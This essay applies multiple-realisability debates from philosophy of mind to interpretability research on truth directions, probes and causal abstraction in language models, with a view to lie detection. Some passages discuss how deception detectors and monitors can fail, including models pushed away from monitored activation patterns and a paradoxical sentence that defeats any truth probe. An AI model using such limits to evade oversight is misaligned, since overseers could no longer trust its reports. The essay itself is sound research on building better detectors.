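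A theory can also distinguish psychological states too finely, as Block and Fodor showed in an objection to Putnam's theory. Suppose that you are most likely to say "damn" when you stub your toe, and someone else is most likely to say "darn". Putnam's table records the probability of every output, so the two of you are in different states, and only one of them can be pain. Each state's identity also depends partly on which states follow it, so if every state can eventually lead to every other, two organisms that differ in one state have none in common. A functionalist therefore has to decide which effects belong to a state's role, and the argument from multiple realisability does not settle this.

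Lawrence Shapiro similarly questioned when realisers count as different. Two waiter's corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium, are not different realisations of a corkscrew, because the metals do not differ in any way that matters for removing corks. He argued that if two devices share the properties that matter for the job, they are not different realisers, but if they share few of those properties, few laws will be true of both. The laws that remain will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice.

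With Thomas Polger, Shapiro later developed these ideas into conditions for genuine multiple realisation:

- The higher-level science puts both things in the same kind.
- The lower-level science puts them in different kinds.
- The features that make them different at the lower level are among those that make them the same at the higher level.
- The lower-level difference is greater than whatever differences the higher-level science already recognises between them.

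The waiter's corkscrew and the winged one plausibly satisfy the third condition, since they differ in the parts that lift the cork. A well-known experiment on ferrets is a weaker example. Researchers redirected the animals' optic nerves to the auditory cortex, and the ferrets could still see to some extent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sceptics reply that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of a visual cortex. The function was therefore less similar to normal sight, and the realiser less different from a visual cortex, than they first appeared.

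Ken Aizawa answered Shapiro with cases where differences cancel out. A circuit with twice the voltage and twice the resistance carries the same current, even though voltage and resistance are the features that determine the current. Mazviita Chirimuuta objected that the fourth condition would exclude many biological systems that keep working after their mechanisms change. This is a reasonable objection to using the conditions as a definition, but they are still useful for deciding whether a reported difference between two realisers is interesting.

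### Three levels of realisation in networks

A neural network is a program that can run on many kinds of chip, but this does not show that what it represents is multiply realisable, because its activations are essentially the same on any chip that runs it correctly. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, reject the inference from being a program to being multiply realisable, and suspect that reasoning of this sort explains much of the thesis's popularity. A description can be abstract simply because it omits detail, as when physicists describe balls rolling down slopes, and omitting a detail does not show that it varies. The phrase "the model's representation of truth" leaves open which direction is involved, but that is no evidence that there are several.

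Truth could have different realisers in networks at three levels:

| Level | What might differ | Classical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Across models | The truth directions of Llama and Gemma | Pain in humans and octopuses |
| Across training runs | The directions of two networks with the same design but different random starting weights | Pain in two people |
| Within one model | The directions for cities and sums, for early and late layers, or for the start and end of a conversation | Several realisers of pain in one person |

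Putnam's examples concern different species, which correspond to different models. Block and Fodor's brain injuries show differences between people, which correspond to differences between training runs. Horgan's suggestion, and Fodor's about a nervous system with many means to one end, correspond to variation within one model. The argument has the same form at each level, because two realisers are enough to show that the role is not identical with either. But evidence of variation at one level isn't evidence of variation at another. We learn nothing from octopuses about whether one person's pain has several realisers, and Llama and Gemma could have different truth directions while each has exactly one. The dispute about truth directions is almost entirely about variation within a model, which the classical authors discussed least and had least evidence for.

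Differences across models and training runs are easy to find and often uninteresting. A direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions cannot be the same as one in a space of 8,192. Even when the dimensions match, two directions can differ for a trivial reason. If someone reorders the numbers in a trained network's residual stream and rearranges the weights to match, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. In the toy model with two-number activations, swapping the numbers turns the direction for sums from (1, −1) into (−1, 1). The cosine similarity of the old and new directions is −1, although the computation is the same. This is like a difference in metal between two corkscrews. Researchers can meaningfully compare directions from separately trained networks only after finding a mapping between the networks' activation spaces.

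This explanation does not apply to two directions at the same layer of one model, because both lie in the same space and the same later weights act on them. If the truth direction at layer 14 differs from the one at layer 25, the network may have passed on one signal in a new format, just as the eye and the visual cortex carry information about the same scene in different forms. The two directions would then belong to two stages of one process. A better candidate for multiple realisation would be two directions at the same layer, where later layers rely on one for some statements and on the other for the rest.

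Lewis's reply also has a greater drawback when applied within a single model. Researchers have to train a new probe for each model anyway, so they lose nothing by restricting an identity to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But restricting it to sentences about cities makes it less useful, because "truth about cities is this direction" and "truth about sums is that one" might both be correct without helping anyone to detect a lie about something else.

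### What would count as two realisers of truth

Applied to a network, the argument's first premise is that a state counts as taking a statement to be true because of its role. Block and Fodor's example of "damn" and "darn" shows that which states qualify depends on how one describes that role. If the role includes the exact words the model produces next, then accepting a claim about Paris and accepting a sum have different roles and cannot be two realisers of one state. If the role requires only that activations differ between true and false statements, then a state that tracks how closely names are associated would qualify on plain sentences about cities. A plausible role lies between these, and might require that the state changes when the model receives evidence, affects what the model infers, and leads the model to say "yes" when someone asks for an honest answer.

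Under Polger and Shapiro's third condition, a low cosine between two probes is not enough to show multiple realisation. The probes may differ mainly in parts of the activation that later layers do not use, in which case their difference is like that between the two metals. Researchers would have to show, through interventions such as steering or patching, that each direction contributes to the model's judgments about its own kind of statement.

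The fourth condition also excludes cases such as layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the probes of Poulis and colleagues read truth far more accurately in city sentences than in sums. A difference between the two directions at that layer would resemble the ferret case, because the supposed second realiser does the job much worse. Layers where probes read both kinds of truth accurately would provide a fairer comparison.

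### Projection as probe transfer

Researchers can measure projection in Kim's sense by training a probe on city sentences and applying it to sums. This is an inference from observed cases to new ones, and the AUROC on sums shows how well it works. If the model has one truth direction and the probe has found it, the probe should transfer, just as findings about one sample of water apply to the next. If cities and sums have unrelated directions, "the model takes this to be true" is like "this is jade", and a probe that works on one subject can't be used to draw conclusions about the other. Such a model would also fail Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement, that one decoding scheme work across subject matters.

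A developer could combine the two probes, using one direction for cities and the other for sums. The combination would be accurate on both but useless for a statement about chemistry. Adding a chemistry direction would fix that, but would not help with history. The complaint about disjunctions therefore applies in practice, because a list of realisers can cover every case observed so far without supporting predictions about the next one.

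Poor transfer does not prove that a model is in this position, because the probes may have missed a direction that works for both subjects, as they did in the toy model. A geologist who made predictions about jade from the colour of a few stones could also fail, even if all jade were one mineral.

Kim's dilemma also allows only two options, while probes transfer to varying degrees. A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 on a new subject projects better than a finding about jade and worse than one about water. It is therefore more useful to ask which changes of material reduce transfer, and by how much, than whether truth is a projectible kind.

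Belief could still be a useful category for networks even if probes did not transfer at all. For example, a model might usually say yes to statements it takes to be true when asked to answer honestly, whether they are about cities or sums and whichever directions represent their truth. This would be a generalisation of the kind that Fodor found in economics. It would help to predict a model's answers but not to build a detector for dishonest ones, because a detector has to read the realisers.

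### Whether realisers are still worth studying

Some philosophers have concluded from multiple realisability that psychologists can ignore the brain. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that this conflates two kinds of autonomy. They agree that multiple realisation supports psychology's ontological autonomy, meaning that its kinds are not identical with physical kinds. But they argue that it does not imply methodological autonomy, meaning that psychologists can and should study the mind without studying what realises it.

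Their example is chess, which people can play with an ordinary set, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing from the shapes of the pieces, but an observer trying to work out the rules could learn a lot from them, because the pieces in the front row all look alike, which suggests that they move alike. A game with coconuts would probably lack this clue, but it is still informative in an ordinary set. Psychologists are like the observer, because they don't already know the rules of the mind.

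McGrath and Russin use this point against two arguments with opposite conclusions. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks at best implement the symbolic processes psychologists already describe, so psychologists have little to learn from them. Bechtel and Mundale argued that psychologists have learned a great deal from neuroscience, so mental states are not multiply realised. Both arguments assume that multiple realisation would make the realisers irrelevant. McGrath and Russin add that Bechtel and Mundale's appeal to grain works poorly for artificial networks. A network could share a brain area with humans only if brain areas were defined entirely by function, and brain areas would then be multiply realisable themselves.

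The objection to methodological autonomy succeeds, but how much one learns from a realiser depends on the level at which realisers vary. In the chess example, the observer has a clue because all the pawns within one set look alike. If they were all different, the observer would have to learn about them one at a time. Researchers can likewise learn about one model by studying its activations even if other models differ from it, but variation within the model limits how far each discovery extends. McGrath and Russin also do not claim that any particular network realises a human mental capacity. They call current networks the most plausible examples so far and leave the demonstration to future work.

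Some AI safety researchers draw a more pessimistic conclusion from variation within a network. They are responding to the research programme that aims to explain and predict a network's behaviour by breaking the network into causal components. They point out that a network's behaviour can stay the same while its activations change substantially, and that networks can partly compensate when researchers disable a layer. They conclude that neural computations are multiply realisable, and that the programme's usefulness for safety has limits which better monitoring techniques will not remove.

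The argument conflates what a network can do with what it ordinarily does. A behaviour that could arise from many activation patterns might still arise from the same one almost every time, and studying that pattern would then be informative, as McGrath and Russin's observer found. The argument is stronger when something pushes a model away from the patterns a monitor detects, because the possible realisers then matter as much as the usual ones. It is therefore a good reason not to depend on a single monitor in adversarial conditions, but weak evidence that truth has several realisers in a model under normal use.

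### Attributing beliefs from behaviour

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) questions the use of probes to find beliefs, but its argument does not rely on multiple realisability. Its main concern is that probes cannot distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A climber who thinks a rope is probably sound may still treat it as unsound because a mistake would be fatal. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly stable across contexts, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes. Either state could guide a model's output, appear across many topics and be reasonably coherent, so a probe trained on statements labelled true or false could be detecting acceptance.

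Friedman and Duede propose that researchers first study how a model's behaviour changes as they vary its training, fixed instructions, prompts, tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they say that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. They also cite experiments by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. Both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models had debated or read about the topic. Friedman and Duede think such results are useful whether or not the models have genuine beliefs, a question they largely set aside.

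Friedman and Duede's argument shows that researchers need to vary the context, but not that they need to look at behaviour instead of activations. To separate belief from acceptance, researchers could change the stakes while holding the evidence fixed, and record both a probe's scores and the model's answers. If the scores changed with the stakes, the probe would be a poor candidate for a belief detector. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that designing suitable data for probes would be its own research task, but this is a practical difficulty rather than an objection in principle.

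Behaviour is also an ambiguous guide to belief. Block and Fodor rejected behaviourism because an organism's behaviour depends on its beliefs, desires, memories and sensory inputs together, so no belief has a fixed pattern of behaviour. A model that starts to defend a false claim might have changed its view or be playing a part, as in the role-play experiments of Sturgeon and colleagues.

Behavioural tests could give a reason to attribute one belief-like state to a model across many topics, if the model used its information about cities and sums in the same way when evidence and stakes changed. But a model with one truth direction and a model with twenty could both pass those tests, so researchers would need to examine a model's internal representations to count the realisers.

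## When internal states count as one representation

To count how many internal states represent truth in a model, researchers need a rule for when two states are the same representation. Herrmann and Levinstein come closest to supplying one in their account of when an internal state is enough like a belief to be called one. They require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each requirement to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. Uniformity is the requirement that concerns sameness, while the other three determine what is being counted.

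### Accuracy, coherence and use

Accuracy means that what a probe reads from the state should be mostly true on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. If a model has beliefs at all, its true ones should help explain why it performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting someone whose language one doesn't know, where it is sensible to start with simple subjects like whether it is raining before harder ones like monetary policy. They considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable when that data includes most of the internet.

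Accuracy alone does not show that a probe has found a representation of truth. Test questions need settled answers, so a probe that detects "true and easy to check online" would score as well on them as one that detects "true". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to the test data of a published probe. Its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even when they included some negated sentences in its training data.

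Coherence requires a probe's readings to fit together. The probe should give the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and if it works on two sentences separately, it should also work on the two joined by "and". Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer is sure that it is either even or odd. Coherence is not enough either, for the reason Farquhar and colleagues proved. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of being true in some other possible world, a property that is perfectly consistent but mostly useless.

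*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests coherence by placing supporting, contradicting or irrelevant sentences before a statement. The probes generally responded to this context, but often did so even when it should have made no difference.

Use means that the model relies on the state as a belief when it computes its output. Suppose a prompt says it is raining and offers an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model switches to the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. Use is difficult to test in general because true beliefs are equally useful to deceptive and honest models, which will act on them differently. *Truth-value judgment in language models* describes a narrower test, in which researchers move a premise's representation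 along the truth direction and check whether the representation of the statement it bears on moves too.

### Whether a functionalist should require uniformity

Uniformity requires one decoding scheme for all subject matters. Herrmann and Levinstein would count two schemes if a model stored truth along the same line for every subject but reversed which end meant true for some of them. They are more lenient about how much uniformity a belief needs. Uniformity can range from a single direction at a single layer that gives the truth of every sentence to no consistent direction even within a narrow topic, and they expect real models to lie somewhere between.

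Herrmann and Levinstein also call the uniformity requirement pragmatic, because its purpose is to make the representation useful to the people reading it. A uniform representation lets them read beliefs on subjects for which they have no labels, as in Kim's projection. Uniformity therefore depends on the methods available. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for logically complex sentences work better at later layers, which looks like a lack of uniformity to someone who reads only one layer. But if a theory predicted the right layer for each sentence, researchers could read all the sentences by one method, and Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as high uniformity.

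A model might instead track truth in a separate way for each subject, with no rule that connects them. Herrmann and Levinstein say such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

A functionalist should not accept uniformity as a condition for having beliefs, because functionalists define a belief by its role, and uniformity concerns how easily an outsider can find whatever plays that role. If someone invented a better decoder, a model that fails the requirement today might pass it, but the model would not have changed and so could not have acquired beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein would probably not object much, since they acknowledge that many accounts of belief need no internal representation at all and say they designed their criteria for the practical problem of reading language models. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's earlier criteria for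 representations in language models don't include uniformity. She requires that a state carry information about a property, that the model use this information, and that the state be able to misrepresent the property.

The functional role of belief does involve something close to uniformity, because beliefs about different subjects combine. Someone who knows how many cities each of two countries has can use what they know about numbers to work out which has more. A functionalist can therefore reasonably require that a model's states about cities and about numbers feed into the same later processes. This requirement applies to the processes that use the states, so a network could meet it with one direction or with twenty.

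### Three tests of sameness

Researchers mostly judge whether two truth directions are one representation by comparing their geometry, checking whether probes transfer, or checking whether the two have the same effect on the model's behaviour. Any of these tests can lead them to mistake two representations for one, or one for two.

The cosine similarity between two directions depends on the scale a network happens to use for each dimension of its activations. In the toy model with two-number activations, the city probe had the direction (1, 1) and the sum probe (1, −1), which are at right angles. If we multiply the second number in every activation by 10 and divide the later weights that read it by 10, the network's outputs stay the same. To give the same scores as before, the two probes must become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and their cosine similarity is now 0.98. If we instead recompute them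 as differences of means, they become proportional to (1, 10) and (1, −10), with a cosine similarity of −0.98. Transformers normalise each activation before a layer reads it, which rules out this exact rescaling. But the scale of a dimension in the raw activations still need not match how much it affects later layers, so the angle between two directions is weak evidence unless we also know how later layers read them.

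Even without a wrongly learned feature or a shared confound, a probe can transfer perfectly when more than one internal state encodes truth. Suppose a network records the truth of every statement twice, along two perpendicular directions, with one copy as a backup. A probe for either direction would transfer perfectly to every subject, so successful transfer can show that a direction is general but not how many such directions there are.

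Causal tests can mislead, though they look more secure. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, questions about capital cities with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons that the correct answer seemed to depend on. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 percent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased questions and new ones. By the usual standards, this would show that the neurons help the model recall capitals. But when Yavuz replaced their values with values from other capital questions, the answers hardly changed, because the neurons had almost the same values on every question. The model needed these neurons to answer well, but they carried little information about which capital was correct.

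In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that take two steps to answer, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate step is Simba and whose answer is Scar. Copying in the values of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model prefer Simba to Scar. Across three models, such swaps flipped the preference on 28 of 32 questions. In 17 of those 28, Yavuz found two groups of neurons that had no neuron in common and could each flip the preference alone.

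We would need more evidence to call these groups two realisers. The neurons' effects mostly added up, and separate groups were more common when the model was less confident in its first answer, so that a smaller push would change that answer. Both findings fit a simpler explanation, in which all 12 neurons push along much the same path and any large enough subset can change the answer. The same caution applies to steering. If two truth directions both make a model answer "true", they may be two representations of truth, two ways of pushing the same later state, or two ways of making the word "true" more likely.

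### One direction made out of many

Transfer and joint classification can also give conflicting results for the same network. Suppose a model stores truth for *n* domains, such as cities, sums and chemistry, on *n* perpendicular axes, one per domain. A true statement has the value +1 on its own domain's axis, a false one has −1, and both have 0 on the other axes. Every axis also has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

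A probe for cities measures only the city axis. Its score on a city statement is ±1 plus noise, so the sign is right with probability Φ(1/σ), where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Its score on a sum is only noise, so the sign is right half the time.

Now average the *n* directions, which amounts to adding up the values on all the axes. A statement from any domain contributes ±1 to the total, because only its own axis carries a signal. The *n* independent noise terms add up to noise with standard deviation σ√*n*. The averaged direction therefore classifies every domain with accuracy Φ(1/(σ√*n*)). For σ = 0.5:

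| Number of domains | City probe on cities | City probe on another domain | Averaged direction on every domain | Cosine of averaged direction with each axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | – | 97.7% | 1 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 50% | 92.1% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 50% | 84.1% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 97.7% | 50% | 69.1% | 0.25 |

This model has *n* representations of truth if we count by transfer, but only one if we count by whether a single direction works in every domain. That direction becomes less accurate as domains are added, though hardly at all when there is less noise. For σ = 0.05 and 16 domains, the averaged direction has an accuracy of Φ(5), or about three errors in ten million statements. A probe trained jointly on many domains can therefore do very well, as some do on real ones, even if the model has no common axis. Testing the probe on a domain left out of training is more informative. The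 direction averaged over the first 16 domains would be right half the time on a seventeenth with its own perpendicular axis, whereas a shared axis would work as well there as in the other domains.

The averaged direction meets two of Harding's three criteria for a representation, because it carries information about truth and can be wrong. Whether it is a representation or something the probe created depends on the third criterion, which is that the network uses it. Later layers might add up the axes, as the probe does, and act on the total. Or they might have a separate mechanism for each domain that reads only that domain's axis.

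Steering along the averaged direction would not distinguish these cases, because it moves every axis at once, so it would change the model's judgments either way. A better experiment is to take a false statement about a city, which has −1 on the city axis, and add 2 on the axis for sums. This raises the total from −1 to +1, so if later layers use the total, the model should treat the statement as true. If they use the city axis separately, the model's judgment should not change.

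If the network adds the axes together, the averaged direction is a representation in its own right, and the separate axes are better described as its parts. If the network reads each axis separately, the averaged direction is a by-product of where the axes lie, and the probe combines them in a way the network never does. Noise gives some reason to expect separate reading. With 16 domains and σ = 0.5, a network that added all the axes together would lose most of its accuracy, while one that first identified the subject and then read the right axis would keep 97.7 percent. When the noise is small, however, adding them loses almost no accuracy and requires a simpler mechanism.

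A researcher could copy the second strategy and build a decoder that identifies the subject before choosing an axis. Whether this would satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein depends on how the decoder chooses the axis. If it follows a rule that also gives the axis for a new subject, it is one method for all domains. If it only looks up the axis in a list, it has the same problem as a disjunction of realisers.

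### Why the decoder has to be restricted

Once decoders are allowed this much complexity, it is unclear where to set the limit. If every sentence produces a different activation, a sufficiently flexible decoder could memorise the correct label for each one and so decode truth perfectly in every domain, from any network. Many researchers hoped that interventions would prevent this, since a decoder that only memorises labels does not show how the network behaves when someone changes its activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions do not prevent it.

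Their target is causal abstraction, a precise account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. It requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as making the matching change in the network. For example, a network might have to decide whether two pairs of objects either both match or both don't. The answer is yes for AA and BB, yes for AB and CD, and no for AA and BC. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. To test whether a network works this way, researchers take the activations thought to store whether the first pair matches, replace them with their values from another input, and see whether the output is the one the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

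Sutter and colleagues showed that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. They assume that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps
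- the network solves the task

The argument relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because each activation identifies its input, the map has enough information to compute what the algorithm would do. It can then insert an activation that produces the required answer, since every output is reachable. The map therefore does the computing, and the network only has to turn the inserted activation into an output.

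Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They trained flexible maps on language models from the Pythia family, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to master the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map fitted the model almost perfectly at every earlier stage.

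Linear maps gave more sensible results, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. But they sometimes scored higher than the network itself, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they have no principled argument for preferring them. Linear maps may miss information that a network uses, but without restricting it to linear maps, the method can find anything. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

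In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that a network carries out an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. They connect this problem to one raised by the philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992), who argued that on a loose enough definition, it is trivial for a physical system to carry out a computation. The familiar argument for linear maps is that later layers can easily read weighted sums. Geiger and others had earlier studied a network that had learned to compare pairs. No set of individual neurons corresponded to the variables of the obvious algorithm, but the researchers found that algorithm just by rotating the activation space.

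This is a good reason to start with linear probes, since it is based on what the network can read rather than what humans find simple. It isn't conclusive, because later layers also process what they read non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a circuit for the same task that computes "the first pair matches" and the final answer, but never "the second pair matches". Comparing the other two always recovers the missing fact, so a suitable map makes the circuit fit the obvious algorithm exactly, even though no component stores that fact. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not show where in a network a variable is represented.

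Any claim about the number of truth representations should therefore specify the decoder. The claim that a model has one may be true for decoders that first identify the subject but false for linear decoders. Testing on new material can partly guard against decoders flexible enough to find a representation the model doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible map failed on sentences with names that were not in its training data. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends other safeguards, such as assigning separate parts of the system to separate variables and intervening on several at once, but concludes that these reduce the problem and don't remove it.

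### Several correct descriptions of one network

Even with a restricted decoder, the evidence may fit several accounts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed the function perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, which assign logical operations such as AND and OR to its neurons. The researchers also started from two possible algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 mappings that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm.

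Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once lowered the count, at least up to four functions. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which must do many things with the same neurons, but nobody can run the exhaustive search on one.

Most of the interpretations are rival descriptions of the same neurons that the tests cannot distinguish, so these numbers do not show that the network realises one function in thousands of ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of a network that does realise one function in two ways. The network copies its input to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either node gives the right output with the other switched off. Preferring the smallest circuit does not settle which one is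 right, because the two are the same size. But if researchers set A to 0 and leave B working, the output still follows the input, which a circuit containing only A could not explain. The corresponding test on B rules out the other small circuit. So researchers can sometimes tell real duplication from ambiguous evidence, provided they intervene on one candidate while the other keeps working.

Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants explanations that predict and control behaviour. This is fair for familiar inputs but less reassuring for lie detection, where two accounts of a model could match on every tested case and differ on a new one.

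Results from real language models conflict on whether different circuits amount to the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits do the same job in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits found under different but equally defensible choices of analysis, and concluded that they were not interchangeable. Part of the disagreement may be about grain, as it was in Bechtel and Mundale's dispute with their opponents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components stay much the same across inputs, but also barely differ between unrelated tasks. It also found that circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary from one input to the next. Researchers will therefore tend to find one mechanism if they use large components and many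 if they use neurons.

### Mental states without a matching variable

The forum post *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* questions the assumption made so far, that if a model takes a statement to be true, some state inside it stores that fact. The post distinguishes intentional descriptions of a model, which attribute beliefs, desires or plans to it, from algorithmic descriptions, which explain how its computation works. A deception detector has to infer intentional descriptions from algorithmic ones, which is easy only if they correspond simply, with one variable for each mental state. Researchers have found something like this for refusal, where one direction reliably makes a model decline a request.

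The post describes several less convenient possibilities:

- An intentional state may consist of simpler ones, each with its own variable.
- A model may represent the same fact in several slightly different ways, perhaps depending on how someone phrases the question.
- The state may emerge from a complicated process without corresponding to any variable, much as stable moving shapes called gliders emerge in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules.

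The post illustrates the last of these with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices, then asks where the university is. The university is the way all these are organised, so there is no further building to find.

Critics raise a related objection to what some interpretability researchers call the strong feature hypothesis, that a network's whole computation consists of directions that each have one understandable meaning. They argue that this only postpones the explanation. If a model knows how a knight moves because it stores the rule along a direction, something must still apply the rule, and that can't always be another stored rule. At some point the network must be disposed to behave correctly without consulting a rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. Suppose a chess program prefers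 one move to another after searching through thousands of positions. The preference must appear somewhere in the program, since the program acts on it, but there may be no place where one could read why the move is better.

How much this matters depends on the state in question. For simple factual statements, probes have already found activations that separate true from false. A model could still know many things only tacitly, working out the answer when asked rather than storing it beforehand. A probe applied before the question would then find nothing, but that would not be evidence of a second representation of truth. The argument is stronger for deception that a model plans in advance. According to the post, this probably requires internal models of the world, the model itself and the user, which may have little in common internally. However, the post describes only possibilities and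 gives no evidence that any particular model works in these ways.

### Tarski's theorem and the universal probe

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma argues that logic alone rules out a universal truth probe. Alfred Tarski proved in 1933 that the truth of arithmetical statements cannot be defined within arithmetic, and Jansma applies the same reasoning to language models with the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe scores the sentence as true, the sentence is false, and if the probe scores it as false, the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument applies to any probe that English can describe, whether or not the probe is linear.

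Jansma also tested this with a simple probe of the model Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 sentences. The probe classified 94 percent of 36 new sentences correctly, but its scores for paradoxical sentences were erratic. The erratic scores add little, since the probe must be wrong about a paradoxical sentence whatever score it gives.

One reply is that truth might come in degrees. A sentence that denies its own truth could then consistently score 0.5, because denying a claim changes its score from *x* to 1 − *x*, and the two are equal at 0.5. Jansma answers with the sentence "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". No score is consistent for this sentence, because a score below 0.5 would make it completely true, so it should score 1, and a score of 0.5 or more would make it completely false, so it should score 0.

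The argument is sound, but it shows only that every truth probe makes a mistake on at least one peculiar sentence, and actual probes already make many mistakes on ordinary ones. The argument also applies only to probes for truth. Suppose a probe perfectly detects what the model believes, and consider the sentence "The probe labels this sentence as not believed by the model." If the model doesn't believe the sentence, the probe labels it as not believed, so the sentence is true but the model doesn't believe it. If the model does believe it, the probe labels it as believed, so the model has a false belief. Neither case is contradictory, so a perfect belief detector, which is what lie detection needs, remains logically possible.

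The argument also does not favour many probes over one. Suppose a developer has one probe for cities, another for sums, and a rule for choosing between them. English can describe the whole arrangement, so it fails in the same way on the sentence "The probe chosen for this sentence scores it FALSE". A further probe could classify that sentence correctly, but someone could then write a new one about the enlarged collection. A probe for cities alone avoids this problem because nobody expects it to handle sentences about probes. A single direction for all factual statements except those about its own scores avoids it for the same reason, and defenders of a single truth direction need only a direction of that kind.

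## The evidence for a single truth direction

Since 2023, researchers have looked for a truth direction, and their results support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the direction is readable, meaning a probe can separate true statements from false ones like those in its training data. A stronger claim is that the direction is shared, so it also separates true statements from false ones on new subjects or in new forms. The strongest is that the model uses the direction, which only an intervention can show. Most of the evidence for a single truth direction concerns the second claim.

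### The first classifiers and negation

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on a model's activations to output the probability that a statement is true. The classifier, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, was accurate on statements about several topics, such as the symbols of chemical elements and the home countries of inventors. This showed that information about a statement's truth could be read from the activations. However, all the training statements were affirmative.

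In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the classifier on the same kinds of statement with "not" added. Its accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even when it had been trained on some negated statements. They concluded that the classifier had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. They also found that contrast-consistent search failed in basic ways.

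### Three explanations and a transfer test

Marks and Tegmark set out three explanations for such failures:

1. The model has no truth direction. It has directions for other things, such as the size of numbers or the association between cities and countries, and each happens to correlate with truth in some dataset.
2. The model has a separate truth direction for each type of statement, such as negations and comparisons.
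3. The model has one truth direction, along with other features whose correlation with truth varies between datasets. A probe trained on one dataset learns a mixture of truth and these features.

To compare them, they wrote simple, uncontroversial statements that the model was likely to know, including 1,496 about cities, 354 about Spanish words, and comparisons between numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine. They also removed obvious clues. For example, each country appeared about as often in false city sentences as in true ones, so a probe could not learn that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

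In the middle layers, the truth directions for plain and negated city sentences were nearly at right angles, and those for "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences were nearly opposite. All three explanations allow for these results, so comparing directions did not show which explanation was right.

In the transfer tests, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were more than 95 percent accurate on the Spanish sentences, in versions of LLaMA-2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the second explanation, at least for these two types of statement, because a direction used only for comparisons should be useless for translations. The first explanation would require number comparisons and translations to share some feature other than truth.

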